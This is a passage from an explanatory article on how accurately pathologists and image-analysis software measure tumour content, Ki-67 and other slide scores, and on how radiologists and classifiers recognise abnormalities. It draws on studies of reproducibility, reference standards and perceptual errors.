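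Some pathologists estimate far more consistently than these studies suggest. *Development of an Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Pathological Tumor Response Assessment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared four pathologists on slides of oesophageal cancer that surgeons had removed after drug treatment. The pathologists estimated how much of the tumour's original area still contained living tumour. A result of 10% or less counts as a major response to treatment, and patients with such a response tend to live longer. The study measured accuracy with R², which is 1 when estimates match the reference perfectly. Two senior pathologists, each with over ten years of specialist experience, scored 0.92 and 0.96. Two junior pathologists with about two years' experience scored 0.56 and 0.55.

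But the reference was a consensus between the same two senior pathologists, who estimated each slide separately and then discussed the ones on which they differed. Their high scores show that two experienced colleagues can give very similar estimates, but they would have scored just as well if both had been 15 points too high on every slide.

The junior pathologists overestimated, and Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to recognition errors. The juniors mistook some reactive cells for dying tumour cells and failed to exclude fibrous tissue between areas of tumour. At least part of what the seniors had learned from experience was what to leave out, and this qualitative skill improved their quantitative estimates.

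### Scores on stained slides

Scoring Ki-67 also requires judging which tumour nuclei are brown. *A bottom-up initiated digital external quality assessment scheme* (Rask, Olofsson and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of a Swedish quality scheme for breast cancer. In the 2023 round, 25 laboratories, three of them Norwegian, received scanned slides of six tumours. They scored Ki-67 by the global method and classed each tumour as low (5% or less), intermediate (6% to 29%) or high (30% or more). Kappa was 0.61 overall and 0.53 for the intermediate group.

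The organisers marked 98% of the Ki-67 answers as correct, but they marked generously, accepting two of the three groups as right for three of the six tumours. The cutoffs also helped, because laboratories agree well on scores below 5% or above 30%. Everyday scoring is less consistent. Rask and colleagues cite a study of the Swedish breast cancer register in which Ki-67 varied more, within and between laboratories, than tumour grade or any of the other standard breast cancer markers.

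The oestrogen receptor score is also a percentage of stained tumour nuclei, but in the 2021 round the laboratories agreed perfectly on whether each of the five tumours reached the 10% cutoff, for a kappa of 1. Four of the tumours had staining in more than half of their nuclei, and the fifth had little or none. A laboratory could have scored any of the first four 40 percentage points too low without changing the result. When the organisers split the results below 10% into 0% and 1% to 9%, kappa fell to 0.79. A high kappa for a percentage score may therefore mean only that no tumour in the test was close to the cutoff.

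For HER2, a protein on the surface of some breast cancer cells, pathologists judge the strength of a stain and give a score of 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. For years the main question was whether a tumour was strongly positive, and the laboratories agreed well on that, with a kappa of 0.94 for a score of 3+ in 2021. Newer drugs also work against tumours with low levels of HER2, so the difference between 0 and 1+ now affects treatment. In 2023, kappa was 0.78 for a score of 0, but 0.44 for 1+ and 0.40 for 2+. Rask and colleagues call it a daunting task to get pathologists to agree on whether staining is weak or moderate. Pathologists estimate the intensity by eye, so counting more carefully would not help.

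### How a wrong percentage can hide a mutation

A high estimate can lead a laboratory to test a sample that contains too little tumour DNA. Suppose every tumour cell carries one mutated and one normal copy of a gene, while every normal cell carries two normal copies. If f is the fraction of cells that are tumour, then

mutated share of all gene copies = f / 2.

Rice describes a lung cancer image in which a committee marked every cell and found 292 tumour cells and 2,855 benign ones, so 9.3% were tumour cells. Moncur said that a laboratory judging by area "could easily get to 20 percent" and accept the sample. A tenth of the gene copies would carry the mutation if 20% were correct, but fewer than a twentieth would at 9.3%.

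That difference is enough to make some tests unreliable. The cobas test looks for mutations in EGFR, a growth gene, to identify lung cancer patients who may benefit from the drug osimertinib. It detects a mutation when more than 5% of the gene's copies carry it. On a sample like the one in the image, the test could easily miss a mutation. The report would then show a negative result alongside an apparently adequate tumour percentage, so the oncologist would have little reason to doubt the result.

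Kogo, Fujimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Tumour content ratio matters for detecting epidermal growth factor receptor mutation*, measured how often the cobas test misses EGFR mutations. They ran it on small biopsies from 132 patients in whom a more sensitive test had found a mutation. The cobas test missed 32 of the 132 mutations. The miss rate was 47% (15 of 32) in samples with less than 10% tumour cells and 17% (17 of 100) in the other samples.

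Twenty-three of the patients with a missed mutation had received an EGFR-blocking drug anyway, and 65% of them responded, compared with 74% among patients whose mutation the test had found. That difference could easily be due to chance. The missed mutations were therefore real, and a doctor who relied on the cobas result alone could have withheld a drug that worked. Kogo and colleagues then took 29 of the missed samples, cut away the surrounding normal tissue under a microscope and repeated the test, which found the mutation in seven. A low estimate of tumour content can prompt a laboratory to take this extra step, so a laboratory that overestimates the content may skip it.

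Dilution by normal cells affects other tests at different levels of tumour content. About 96% of high-grade serous ovarian cancers carry a mutation in the gene TP53. *Comprehensive assessment of homologous recombination deficiency via simultaneous methylation and mutation analysis* reports that sequencing found a TP53 mutation in 91% of ovarian samples with at least 30% tumour cells, but in only 68% of samples with fewer. *CG>TG mutation frequency as negative predictor of homologous recombination deficiency* simulated dilution by mixing tumour DNA data with data from normal tissue. The accuracy of a standard score for faulty DNA repair fell from 88% at 60% tumour content to 55% at 10%, barely better than guessing. For one widely used panel of tests, the minimum tumour content ranges from 9.8% to 35% depending on the marker, according to *Precision needle-punch tumor enrichment from paraffin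 blocks*. A 15-point error in estimating tumour content can therefore be harmless for one result and serious for another on the same report.

Some laboratories also feed the pathologist's percentage directly into a calculation. Tumour cells sometimes carry extra copies of a gene, and the sequencing machine sees only the average over tumour and normal cells. The software at the Monza hospital corrects for this. Its formula amounts to

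copies per tumour cell = 2 + (C − 2) / f,

where C is the average number of copies in the sample and f is again the fraction of tumour cells. If C is 3.5 and the pathologist enters 60%, the result is 4.5 copies. If the true fraction is 30%, the result should be 7. One of the laboratory's criteria for reporting a gain is a level of at least 5 copies, so the overestimate could hide it.

When L'Imperio and colleagues replaced the pathologist's percentages with lower ones from a counting program in the 2024 study, the number of gains that met the reporting criteria rose from 7 to 13. In one patient, whose tumour percentage had originally been 90%, the recalculation revealed extra copies of MET, a gene that can make lung cancer resistant to EGFR-blocking drugs. The formula produces a higher copy number whenever the percentage goes down, so the increase alone does not prove that all the additional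 gains were real.

Underestimating the proportion of tumour cells can instead leave a sample untested. In the survey that Rice describes, 31 of the 57 laboratories did not run the test when a sample fell below their minimum. The patient may then need a second biopsy. *A Multicenter Investigation of Minimally Invasive Sample Processing and the Pre-Analytic Assessment* reports that, of 3,705 small lung cancer samples, 80.6% were adequate with a minimum of 10% tumour cells and 88.9% with a minimum of 5%. The difference is 307 samples, and classifying them correctly depends on someone telling, for example, 7% from 11%, usually by eye.

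Nobody knows how many patients these errors harm. In ASTRAL, two widely used gene panels gave a result for 99.2% and 94.5% of samples, but those figures count any false negatives as results. Local pathologists had estimated four of the five failed samples at 30% or more, while the committee estimated all five at below 30%.

Other evidence suggests that the harm is limited. *RAS testing in metastatic colorectal cancer* reports excellent agreement among 17 Dutch centres on mutations in the RAS genes. Pathologists' median estimate of the percentage of tumour cells was higher for samples that tested negative (60%) than for samples with a mutation (50%), the opposite of what we would expect if dilution had hidden many mutations. In Monza, where the hospital used modern sequencing, samples below 20% by the program's count were about as likely to show a mutation as samples above it. Only 17 samples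 were below 20%, too few to be conclusive, but L'Imperio and colleagues think that laboratories should reconsider the cutoff. As tests become more sensitive, a given error in the percentage should hide fewer simple mutations, though it will still distort any calculation that uses the percentage.

Laboratories also make mistakes unrelated to estimating. In 2017 the European scheme included a sample with no tumour, and 33 of 105 laboratories reported that its genes were normal. They should have reported that there was no tumour to test.

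### Agreement on diagnosis

Clinicians' measurement errors support a contrast between measurement and recognition only if clinicians are better at recognition. The best-known test of this is an American study in which pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that they agreed with an expert panel's diagnosis 75% of the time. Agreement was highest for invasive cancer and lower for carcinoma in situ and for atypical hyperplasia, an abnormal growth of cells that falls short of cancer. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Cancer diagnostics I*, the three panel members were themselves unanimous on only about 75% of the slides before they discussed them.

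The 75% figure probably understates how well pathologists agree in daily practice, because the researchers chose a high proportion of difficult cases. Invasive cancer made up 23 of the 240 slides, or about 10%, compared with almost a quarter of American breast biopsies. Atypical hyperplasia made up 30% of the slides. CancerNetwork's *Pathologists Often Disagree on Breast Biopsy Findings* quotes a commentary which concludes that pathologists make most diagnoses readily and accurately, especially at the benign and invasive ends of the range.

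Skin biopsies of pigmented growths show the same pattern more sharply. Pathologists matched a consensus of experienced colleagues on 92% of readings in the mildest of five classes and 72% in the most serious, but on only 25% to 43% in the three classes between. Because most biopsies in practice belong to the easier classes, an expert panel would still confirm an estimated 83% of diagnoses.

Pathologists tend to disagree about intermediate cases, both when they diagnose and when they measure. They agree on obvious cancer and obviously benign tissue, but not on atypical hyperplasia. Similarly, they agree that a tumour with 90% stained nuclei is above a 10% cutoff, but disagree about whether a sample has 15% or 25% tumour cells.

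In 2023 the laboratories in the Swedish scheme both graded the same six breast cancers and scored their Ki-67. Kappa was 0.64 for grade and 0.61 for Ki-67, a difference well within the margin of error. Grade is partly a count, because one of its three parts is the frequency of dividing cells. The other two, the shape of the glands and the appearance of the nuclei, are largely qualitative. Grade also affects treatment in much the same way as Ki-67. Under Swedish guidelines, patients with some grade 3 tumours are offered chemotherapy, while those with otherwise similar grade 1 tumours are offered hormone treatment alone. The comparison gives no sign of the wide gap that Bankhead and others describe, but six tumours are too few to rule out a real difference, and kappa depends on the choice of cases and the number of categories.

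The gap between how well pathologists recognise cells and how well they estimate quantities is clearest when they judge percentages at a glance on a fine scale. Their estimates of tumour cell percentage are often off by 20 percentage points, even when they can clearly identify the tumour cells. When laboratories only sort tumours into a few broad groups, they agree with each other about as well on quantities as on grades.

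Pathologists can also correct a wrong estimate more easily than a wrong diagnosis. A pathologist who doubts an estimate of 20% can check it by counting the cells, as the specialist in the smear study did. Counting can't settle doubts about a diagnosis of atypical hyperplasia. The pathologist can ask for more stains or a second opinion, but the three breast experts disagreed at first on a quarter of the slides.

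## How software turns an image into a number, and where it goes wrong

Measuring software doesn't round to the nearest ten or confuse area with number. But it makes most of its errors before it starts counting, when it has to find and classify nuclei using only the colour values in a digital image.

### From pixels to a percentage

A slide scanner records each point of the tissue as a pixel with three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 (dark) and 255 (bright). The image is often more than 100,000 pixels in both width and height, so it contains billions of numbers. Each operation that software performs on them is simple, as Bankhead points out, but a program may chain together hundreds, and the success of the whole analysis can depend on a single cut-off value.

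On a Ki-67 slide, the program first separates the brown stain from the blue one, a step known as colour deconvolution. It relies on the fact that stains absorb light, and that their absorption adds up when expressed as a logarithm:

optical density = −log₁₀(light through the tissue / light through clear glass).

A spot that lets through a tenth of the blue light has an optical density of 1 in blue. Each stain absorbs red, green and blue light in its own fixed proportions. The program can therefore use the three densities at a pixel to calculate how much of each stain is present. It produces one grey image for the brown stain and one for the blue.

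The software next finds the nuclei. A conventional program smooths the image, applies filters that bring out blobs about the size of a nucleus, and uses a threshold to separate them from the background. Further operations split nuclei that touch. *Immunohistochemical Staining Properties of Osteopontin and Ki-67 in Feline Meningiomas*, a study of brain tumours in cats, describes a complete procedure of this kind. The researchers outlined the tumour by hand. A free program, FIJI, then separated the stains, removed the background, evened out the contrast and outlined the brown and blue nuclei. It discarded anything smaller than 13 square micrometres or larger than 130, to eliminate specks of stain and other artefacts. The index was the brown share of what remained. People chose these limits, which would have excluded a real tumour nucleus of 135 square micrometres.

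Newer programs use neural networks trained on images in which the nuclei are already marked. The network learns its own filters from these examples, so it can detect patterns that a programmer would not think to describe. Bankhead compared a learned detector, StarDist, with the conventional one in QuPath on one field stained purple and pink. The two detectors found similar numbers of nuclei (319 and 331), but StarDist drew more regular outlines and did better where nuclei were packed together.

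The program then classifies each outlined nucleus. It may separate tumour cells from other cells by size and shape, or use a second trained model to mark out the tumour tissue first. It then compares the amount of brown in each nucleus with a cut-off and counts the nuclei.

Software for CT and MRI scans works in a similar way. It labels each voxel (a pixel with depth) as inside or outside a structure, and then calculates

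volume = number of voxels inside × volume of one voxel.

If voxels measure 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 mm, each has a volume of 0.49 mm³. A round lung nodule 10 mm across has a volume of 524 mm³ and fills about 1,070 of them. If the program draws the border half a millimetre too far out on every side, which is less than the width of a voxel, the diameter becomes 11 mm and the volume 697 mm³, a third too large. The error comes from the border, since the multiplication is correct.

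### When errors cancel and when they do not

Suppose a region contains 1,000 tumour nuclei, of which 200 are positive, so the true Ki-67 index is 20%. A program that finds 90% of each kind will mark 180 positive and 720 negative nuclei. It has missed 100 nuclei, but it still reports 180/900, or 20%, because it missed the same proportion of each kind.

Now suppose that the program also counts 150 lymphocytes as negative tumour nuclei. It will report 180/1,050, or 17.1%. If a person looks at the marks and excludes the lymphocytes, the result goes back to 20%, although the 100 missed nuclei are still missing. In general,

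reported index = aP / (aP + bN + F),

where P and N are the true numbers of positive and negative tumour nuclei, a and b are the shares of each that the program finds and labels correctly, and F is the number of other objects it counts as negative. Missed nuclei do no harm to the percentage only if a equals b. A program that found 90% of the blue nuclei but half of the brown ones would report 100/820, or 12.2%.

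Real programs do miss brown nuclei more often. In *K-CLUE*, Vieira, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran five current detectors on 56 small images of Ki-67-stained breast cancer in which a pathologist had marked 5,785 nuclei. The best detector found 80% of them, and the other four found between 36% and 64%. For each detector, about nine in ten of the objects it marked were real nuclei. Two of the weaker detectors were trained mainly on purple and pink slides, where all nuclei look blue or purple, and they often missed the brown ones. Bankhead also points out that detection failures are more common with particular kinds of cell.

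Vieira and colleagues also tested complete programs that both find and classify nuclei. In these images 28.5% of the marked nuclei were positive. The published accuracy figures make it possible to work out the index each program would have reported for all 56 images together:

| Program | Positive nuclei correctly marked | Negative nuclei correctly marked | Implied index (true value 28.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
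| K-CLUE | 81% | 76% | 29.4% |
| Same detector with a single brown cut-off | 62% | 78% | 20.7% |
| DeepLIIF | 78% | 78% | 25.4% |
| IHCScoreGAN | 64% | 71% | 21.9% |

K-CLUE, the researchers' own program, missed or misclassified about a fifth of the nuclei but came within a point of the true value. When the same detector used the single cut-off, it lost many faintly stained positive nuclei and the index fell by almost eight points. DeepLIIF found equal shares of the positive and negative nuclei, but it also wrongly marked many objects as negative nuclei, which had the same effect as the lymphocytes in the example.

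Pooling the images makes K-CLUE look better than it would in use. Its count of positive nuclei was off by an average of 5.5 per image, in images that held about 29. It also does not distinguish tumour cells from lymphocytes, which Vieira and colleagues list as future work.

Commercial software can be further off when nobody has adjusted it. *A methodology to ensure and improve accuracy of Ki67 labelling index estimation* tested a widely used program on small spots of tissue from 164 breast cancers. The average index was 40.2% by hand count and 25.9% by the program on its default settings. The program marked an average of 4,385 nuclei per spot, compared with 2,659 by hand. Many of the extra objects were probably small and blue, because the default settings accepted anything above 20 square micrometres. After the researchers doubled that minimum, tightened the limits on shape and allowed fainter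 brown to count as positive, the program's average index rose to 36.5%.

Learned classifiers can also sort nuclei by the wrong property. K-CLUE describes each nucleus with features from an existing neural network and splits the nuclei into two groups without labelled examples. With features from one network, HoVer-NeXt, the split mostly followed nuclear size, and 47% of the negative nuclei were placed in the positive group. The features contained information about staining, but size varied more and so dominated the grouping. After Vieira and colleagues rescaled the features to give each the same weight, at most 3% of the negative nuclei were in the wrong group. Bankhead had warned in 2022 that nuclear size could influence a learned Ki-67 classifier in this way.

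### Mimics, artefacts and unclear borders

The hardest objects for a detector are those that closely resemble its target. Mitotic figures, which are dividing cells, are a good test because dying cells, very dark nuclei, inflammatory cells and specks of ink can look like them. Pathologists count mitotic figures on ordinary purple and pink slides to grade many types of tumour, usually in the area of about 2 square millimetres where they are most numerous.

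The 2025 MIDOG competition tested teams' mitosis detectors on tumours that the organisers had kept hidden. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 122 human, dog and cat tumours of 12 types. Earlier competitions had used only hot spots chosen by experts. This time the organisers added areas picked at random and areas a pathologist had chosen because they were full of mimics or artefacts. The table gives averages across the teams. Recall is another name for sensitivity, precision is the share of marks that are correct, and F1 combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score.

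| Area | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spots | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Random areas | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Areas rich in mimics | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The detectors found about two-thirds of the mitotic figures in all three kinds of area, but the share of their marks that were false rose from a fifth in hot spots to three-fifths in areas rich in mimics. At these rates, 100 real mitotic figures would give a count of about 85 in a hot spot, 112 in a random area and 166 in an area rich in mimics. A program that searches a whole slide for the busiest area could therefore select a patch of dying cells. Aubreville and colleagues advise against using current detectors on whole slides unless someone has tested them there or on a wider choice of areas. A detector's score in hot spots also poorly predicted how well it handled mimics.

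The winning team's overall F1 was 0.740. Scores varied widely by tumour type. The median across teams was 0.81 for a blood-vessel tumour in dogs and 0.44 for human glioblastoma, a brain cancer, although the glioblastoma samples contained very few mitotic figures. Some of the apparent errors may come from the reference standard, because a detector could lose points on cells that specialists disagreed about. The first pathologist used a stain that marks dividing cells, while the second saw only the ordinary image. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.48, and a third pathologist settled the disagreements.

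Touching nuclei cause a different error. In *Introduction to Digital Image Analysis in Whole-slide Imaging*, Aeffner, Zarella and colleagues (2019) explain that a program may merge neighbouring nuclei into one object, and that settings that prevent this may split single nuclei. In the study of 164 breast cancers, crowded nuclei sometimes merged into objects so large that the program discarded them. The program missed more nuclei as the index and the number of cells rose. It missed positive nuclei more often than negative ones, so it underestimated the index in tumours where the index was high.

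Folds, dead tissue and poor focus make software detect false objects or miss real ones, unless the person choosing the region to analyse avoids them. The tumour's border is harder to deal with, because software needs an exact line even where tumour cells mingle with normal tissue. Bankhead notes that a program may draw quite different borders for images of the same slide from two scanners.

Staining a neighbouring section for a protein that tumour cells carry and lymphocytes lack can help the software. Koopman, Buikema and colleagues (2018), in *Digital image analysis of Ki67 proliferation index in breast cancer*, stained neighbouring sections from 154 breast cancers for cytokeratin, a protein of the cells that line ducts and glands. The program can then count Ki-67 only where the neighbouring section shows cytokeratin. This should exclude most of the 150 lymphocytes in the example above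 from the count. It can't exclude carcinoma in situ, because those cells carry cytokeratin too, so a pathologist still has to mark that out.

### New scanners and stains

A fixed cut-off is reliable only if the same nucleus always produces the same pixel values. Suppose a program counts a nucleus as positive if its average brightness is below 210, and one faintly brown nucleus measures 205. If a new scanner makes everything 10 units brighter, that nucleus will measure 215 and be counted as negative. Thicker sections or a stronger batch of stain can shift values the other way.

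Bankhead measured the Ki-67 index of the same field on two scanners, with different thresholds. Changing the scanner or a threshold could change the index substantially, though usually in a predictable direction. If the threshold for detecting a nucleus is too high, the program misses negative nuclei and the index rises. If the threshold for brown is too high, the program counts positive nuclei as negative and the index falls. Someone who knows this can often see the fault in the marked image and correct the setting. Locking the settings gives consistent results only if the laboratory also keeps constant everything that affects the colours.

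In *An international multicenter study to evaluate reproducibility of automated scoring*, Rimm, Leung and others in the Ki-67 working group tested how much such differences affect agreement between laboratories. Fourteen laboratories scanned and scored stained slides from the 30 breast biopsies that Leung and colleagues had used. Each laboratory worked in its own way, and between them they used seven kinds of scanner and ten software packages. The ICC was 0.83, or 0.86 after one laboratory corrected results that it had produced without following its own procedures. Trained scorers working by eye to a common standard had reached 0.87, so the laboratories using software agreed about as well without one.

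That level of agreement still left many patients' categories uncertain. When Rimm and colleagues sorted the scores into below 10%, 10% to 20%, and above 20%, all the laboratories agreed on only 11 of the 30 tumours. Some laboratories scored consistently high and others consistently low, presumably because of the thresholds in their software. Because these differences are consistent, laboratories could reduce them by calibrating their programs on a shared set of slides.

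Some tests have found that changing the scanner or staining protocol has little effect. *Association of artificial intelligence-powered and manual quantification of programmed death-ligand 1 (PD-L1)* reports no significant difference between two scanners in the percentage of stained tumour cells, though on only six slides. In a 2026 study of skin tumours in dogs, *Revisiting Ki-67 Assessment in Canine Mast Cell Tumours*, moderately stained nuclei averaged 64 on the brightness scale under a German staining protocol and 66 under a Swiss one. The researchers had chosen the boundaries between weak, moderate and strong staining by looking at the slides, so these measurements depended partly on visual judgement.

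Manufacturers can avoid the problem by tying a program to one scanner. *Ki-67 Proliferation Index in Pulmonary Neuroendocrine Neoplasms* compared two commercial programs and had to scan its slides on two machines to meet the programs' requirements. Colour normalisation, which adjusts each image to match a standard, is more flexible. Aeffner and colleagues report that many methods cut colour variation by half or more, although they can also distort the image. No image adjustment can make up for tissue that failed to take up the stain. *Ki-67 in endometrial cancer* found much lower scores on slides stained three months or more after cutting.

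Similar shifts can also affect learned detectors. Vieira and colleagues ran their programs, without changing their design, on a second collection of breast cancer images with a different scanning resolution. K-CLUE's F1 for positive nuclei fell from 0.85 to 0.80, and DeepLIIF's from 0.74 to 0.68, while IHCScoreGAN's rose slightly. On the second collection, K-CLUE marked about 17% too many positive nuclei and 11% too few negative ones, so the errors no longer cancelled out. If the test images had the same share of positive cells as the whole collection, about 35%, K-CLUE would have reported about 41%.

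Simple colour measurements that combined several ways of describing colour did about as well as the neural network features on both collections. One description that had worked well alone on the first collection scored only 0.58 for positive nuclei on the second. Most of K-CLUE's remaining errors were in finding nuclei. Among the nuclei it found in the first collection, its F1 for positive nuclei was 0.95.

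### Repeatable results can be wrong

A program run twice on the same image will normally give the same answer, while a pathologist estimating by eye may not. Bankhead warns that this consistency can create an "illusion of objectivity". A program that mistakes lymphocytes for tumour cells, for example, will make the same error each time it analyses the image.

Schoenpflug, Chatzipli and colleagues (2024), in *Tumour purity assessment with deep learning in colorectal cancer*, show that a highly repeatable measurement isn't necessarily accurate. They applied a cell-counting network called SoftCTM to slides from 1,097 patients with bowel cancer, inside tumour areas that a pathologist had outlined. When they ran it again on 50 slides, the two sets of results had a correlation of 1.0. But the average tumour content depended heavily on the method: 58.9% by SoftCTM, 35.9% by pathologists' estimates,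 62.7% by a calculation from DNA methylation (chemical tags on the DNA) and 79.2% by one from gene activity.

Schoenpflug and colleagues had no hand count against which to check SoftCTM's result. They describe it as a more reliable middle ground, but falling between two other values does not make a value more likely to be right. In the Monza study of lung cancer, pathologists estimated far more tumour than a hand count found. In Schoenpflug's study, pathologists estimated far less than the software did. Either these pathologists underestimated the tumour, or SoftCTM counted too many tumour cells, or both. Changing the method altered 6% to 13% of the calls on whether a stretch of DNA had extra or missing copies.

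Developers usually test measuring software against pathologists' estimates, which can be misleading because the estimates contain errors too. *The Gold Standard Paradox in Digital Image Analysis* describes this problem. In the bowel cancer study, two pathologists' estimates of tumour content for the same patients had a correlation of 0.59. If their errors were independent and similar in size, each pathologist's estimates would have a correlation of √0.59, or 0.77, with the true values. A perfect program would therefore score only 0.77 against either pathologist, and a program trained to copy one pathologist's biases could score higher against that pathologist.

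### Better reference standards

Counting by hand is the most direct alternative, but counting every cell on a slide is impractical. Stereology, a set of methods for fair sampling, lets an observer count only some of them. In the study of 164 breast cancers, the researchers laid a regular grid of small square frames over each spot of tissue. The frames covered about a quarter of the area, and an observer marked each tumour nucleus inside them as positive or negative. To avoid inflating the count, the observer left out nuclei that touched the left or bottom edge of a frame. Counting a spot one millimetre across took about half an hour.

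Three observers made independent counts in 30 of the spots, and their results for each spot had an average standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The figure was 10.9 points for five pathologists who estimated the same spots by eye. Across all 164 spots, the pathologists' individual averages ranged from 24% to 44%, while counting gave 40%. The program's default result was 26%, which would have looked almost unbiased if it had been tested only against the pathologist who averaged 24%.

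With the count as a reference, the researchers could measure the program's bias and correct it. For tumours below 40% they used

corrected index = 1.15 × program's index − 4.4.

After this correction, the program misclassified 5% to 7% of tumours at cut-offs of 10%, 15% and 20%, compared with 11% to 18% for the median of the five pathologists' estimates. The program did poorly on tumours with little staining. Before the correction, it placed 12 of the 16 tumours with a true index of 10% or less above the 10% cut-off, and after the correction it still misplaced six. The researchers tuned and tested the program on the same tumours, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

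A hand count corrects errors in estimating quantity, but people still have to recognise the cells. If they share a mistaken idea of what a tumour cell looks like, their count will include that mistake, and so will the results of any program calibrated to it.

Tumour cell percentage can also be checked from the DNA, without relying on anyone's eyes. If each tumour cell has one mutated and one normal copy of a gene, doubling the mutated share of the copies gives the tumour fraction. Extra copies make this estimate wrong. If each tumour cell had three mutated copies and one normal one, a sample with 30% tumour cells would show the mutation in 35% of copies, and doubling that would give 69%. Programs such as *qpure* apply a statistical model to variants across the whole genome to allow for extra copies and for differences between cells in the same tumour. One advantage is that they measure the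 DNA sample that the laboratory will test, whereas the slide may come from a slightly different piece of tissue.

*Impact of Preanalytical and Analytical Factors on AI-based Tumor Cell Content Quantification* (Gachechiladze, 2025) compares estimates of tumor cell content made by pathologists, by AI and from molecular data in routine work at University Hospital Zurich. Across 283 samples from five types of cancer, the correlation between the pathologists' estimates and the AI's was 0.41. The correlation with the molecular estimates was 0.48 for the pathologists and 0.61 for the AI. A test that used only pathologists as the reference would have made the AI look poor, even though the AI agreed with the molecular estimates better than the pathologists did.

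The Zurich result favours the software, but a correlation does not show whether its measurements are consistently too high or too low. The software performed worse on samples with very many cells, technical artefacts or dead tissue, all common problems for cell detectors.

The molecular estimates also have errors. *Systematic Assessment of Tumor Purity and Its Clinical Implications* notes that it remains unclear how much they vary with the method and with the choice of DNA or RNA. A DNA-based method can also fail to produce an estimate when a tumour has no gained or lost stretches of DNA, as happened with four samples in *A molecular phenotypic map of malignant pleural mesothelioma*, a study of cancers of the lining of the lung. Pathologists estimated the tumour content of those four samples at 10% to 40%, while the RNA-based estimates were 53% to 69%.

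## Recognising and interpreting: people, image classifiers and vision-language models

Measurement software makes most of its errors in identifying objects, which Bankhead and others regard as the pathologist's strength. Psychologists have studied expert recognition mostly in radiologists, often by giving them very little time to view an image.

### The half-second impression

Evans, Wolfe and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms of both breasts for a quarter of a second to two seconds. Some contained a subtle mass or tissue distortion, 10 to 48 mm across, of a kind experts often miss even with unlimited time. *Finding cancer in mammograms* reports the results as d′, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of image apart, where 0 means guessing. The radiologists' average d′ was about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and rose to about 1 after two seconds. Novices did no better than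 chance.

If half the images are abnormal and the reader leans towards neither answer,

share of correct answers = Φ(d′ / 2),

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. A d′ of 0.7 then means 64% correct, and a d′ of 1 means 69%. The impression is real, but far too weak to base a diagnosis on.

In another task, the radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second and then clicked on a blank outline of the breasts to mark the abnormality. Their clicks were no more accurate than chance. They could tell that something was wrong without knowing where it was, so Evans and colleagues concluded that this impression comes from the image as a whole.

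Some fast impressions do point to a location. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* describes two types, one that guides the eyes to a target and one that comes from the overall texture of the tissue. An experiment with chest X-rays, *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, fits the first type. When radiologists briefly saw an X-ray with a nodule in one lung, their attention shifted towards that side, although the nodule was irrelevant to their task. When the task was to find the nodules, their accuracy was 64%.

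Radiologists can detect the texture signal without a visible cancer, even in the healthy breast of a woman who has cancer in the other one. *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* found the signal in mammograms taken two years before the cancer was discovered, and in every comparison, some radiologists were better than others at detecting it. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* found that the signal was about equally strong with half a second of viewing and with unlimited time. Untrained people performed at chance however long they looked.

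Software can capture part of this signal. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that measurements of a mammogram's texture predict how abnormal it will seem to a radiologist at first sight.

### Mimics and the patient's history

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the dominant theory of how clinicians decide, in which they alternate between two kinds of thinking. Radiologists make a diagnosis immediately when they recognise a familiar pattern, and reason through the possibilities when no pattern fits at once.

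The fast process can mistake harmless findings for disease when the two look alike, so the slow one has to correct the error. That takes experience, which the junior pathologists in the oesophageal cancer study lacked. Lookalikes also cause errors in software, including the mitosis detectors in the MIDOG competition.

Clinicians also use information that isn't in the image. Radiologists have two ways to score prostate MRI scans from 1 to 5 for suspicion of cancer. In *CONTEXT-PCa*, Huang, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain that a PI-RADS score is based on the images alone. A Likert score, which their London hospital uses, lets the radiologist also consider the patient's history, including earlier biopsies and the blood level of PSA, a protein that often rises with prostate cancer.

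The history matters because the same scan can mean different things in different patients. Suppose a scan looks suspicious in 90% of men with significant cancer and in 30% of men without it. Then

odds of cancer after a suspicious scan = odds before the scan × 0.9 / 0.3.

If a man's age and blood tests put his chance of cancer at 20%, a suspicious scan raises it to 43%. If they put it at 50%, the scan raises it to 75%.

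A program can also use this information, much of which is numerical. But Huang and colleagues report that adding clinical data to MRI-based AI gave a clear improvement in some earlier studies and no significant benefit in others, and that the result could depend heavily on how the developers combined the two. They plan to test this on five years of scans from their hospital.

### What experts overlook

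In 2013 Drew and colleagues gave 24 experienced radiologists five CT scans of the lungs and asked them to find nodules. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* adds that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it, according to eye tracking.

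Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people miss something obvious because they are busy with another task. The radiologists in the study still did slightly better than the novices, none of whom noticed the gorilla. But according to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, expertise can also make the problem worse.

The gorilla test was partly unfair, because radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla and this one was dark while the nodules were bright. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the problem in radiology, and some of them used findings that matter to patients, such as a large mass in the breast. In a related error, radiologists who find one abnormality become less likely to notice the next. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* calls this "satisfaction of search". It also points out that hospitals expect radiologists to report findings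 unrelated to the reason for the scan, and train them to look for these.

In the experiment that inspired Drew and colleagues, people watched a basketball video and counted the passes. Most counted accurately, and many failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Counting takes up attention people need to notice the unexpected. A pathologist counting 400 nuclei may therefore be less able to recognise what else is on the slide, which is a reason to give the count to software even when the pathologist would count correctly.

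### Classifiers and specialists on prostate MRI

Recognition once seemed to be the half of the clinician's work that was safe from automation. Prostate MRI is a good test of this because researchers have compared image classifiers with many radiologists there. The task is to decide whether a man has clinically significant cancer, meaning grade group 2 or higher on the five-step scale that pathologists use for prostate biopsies.

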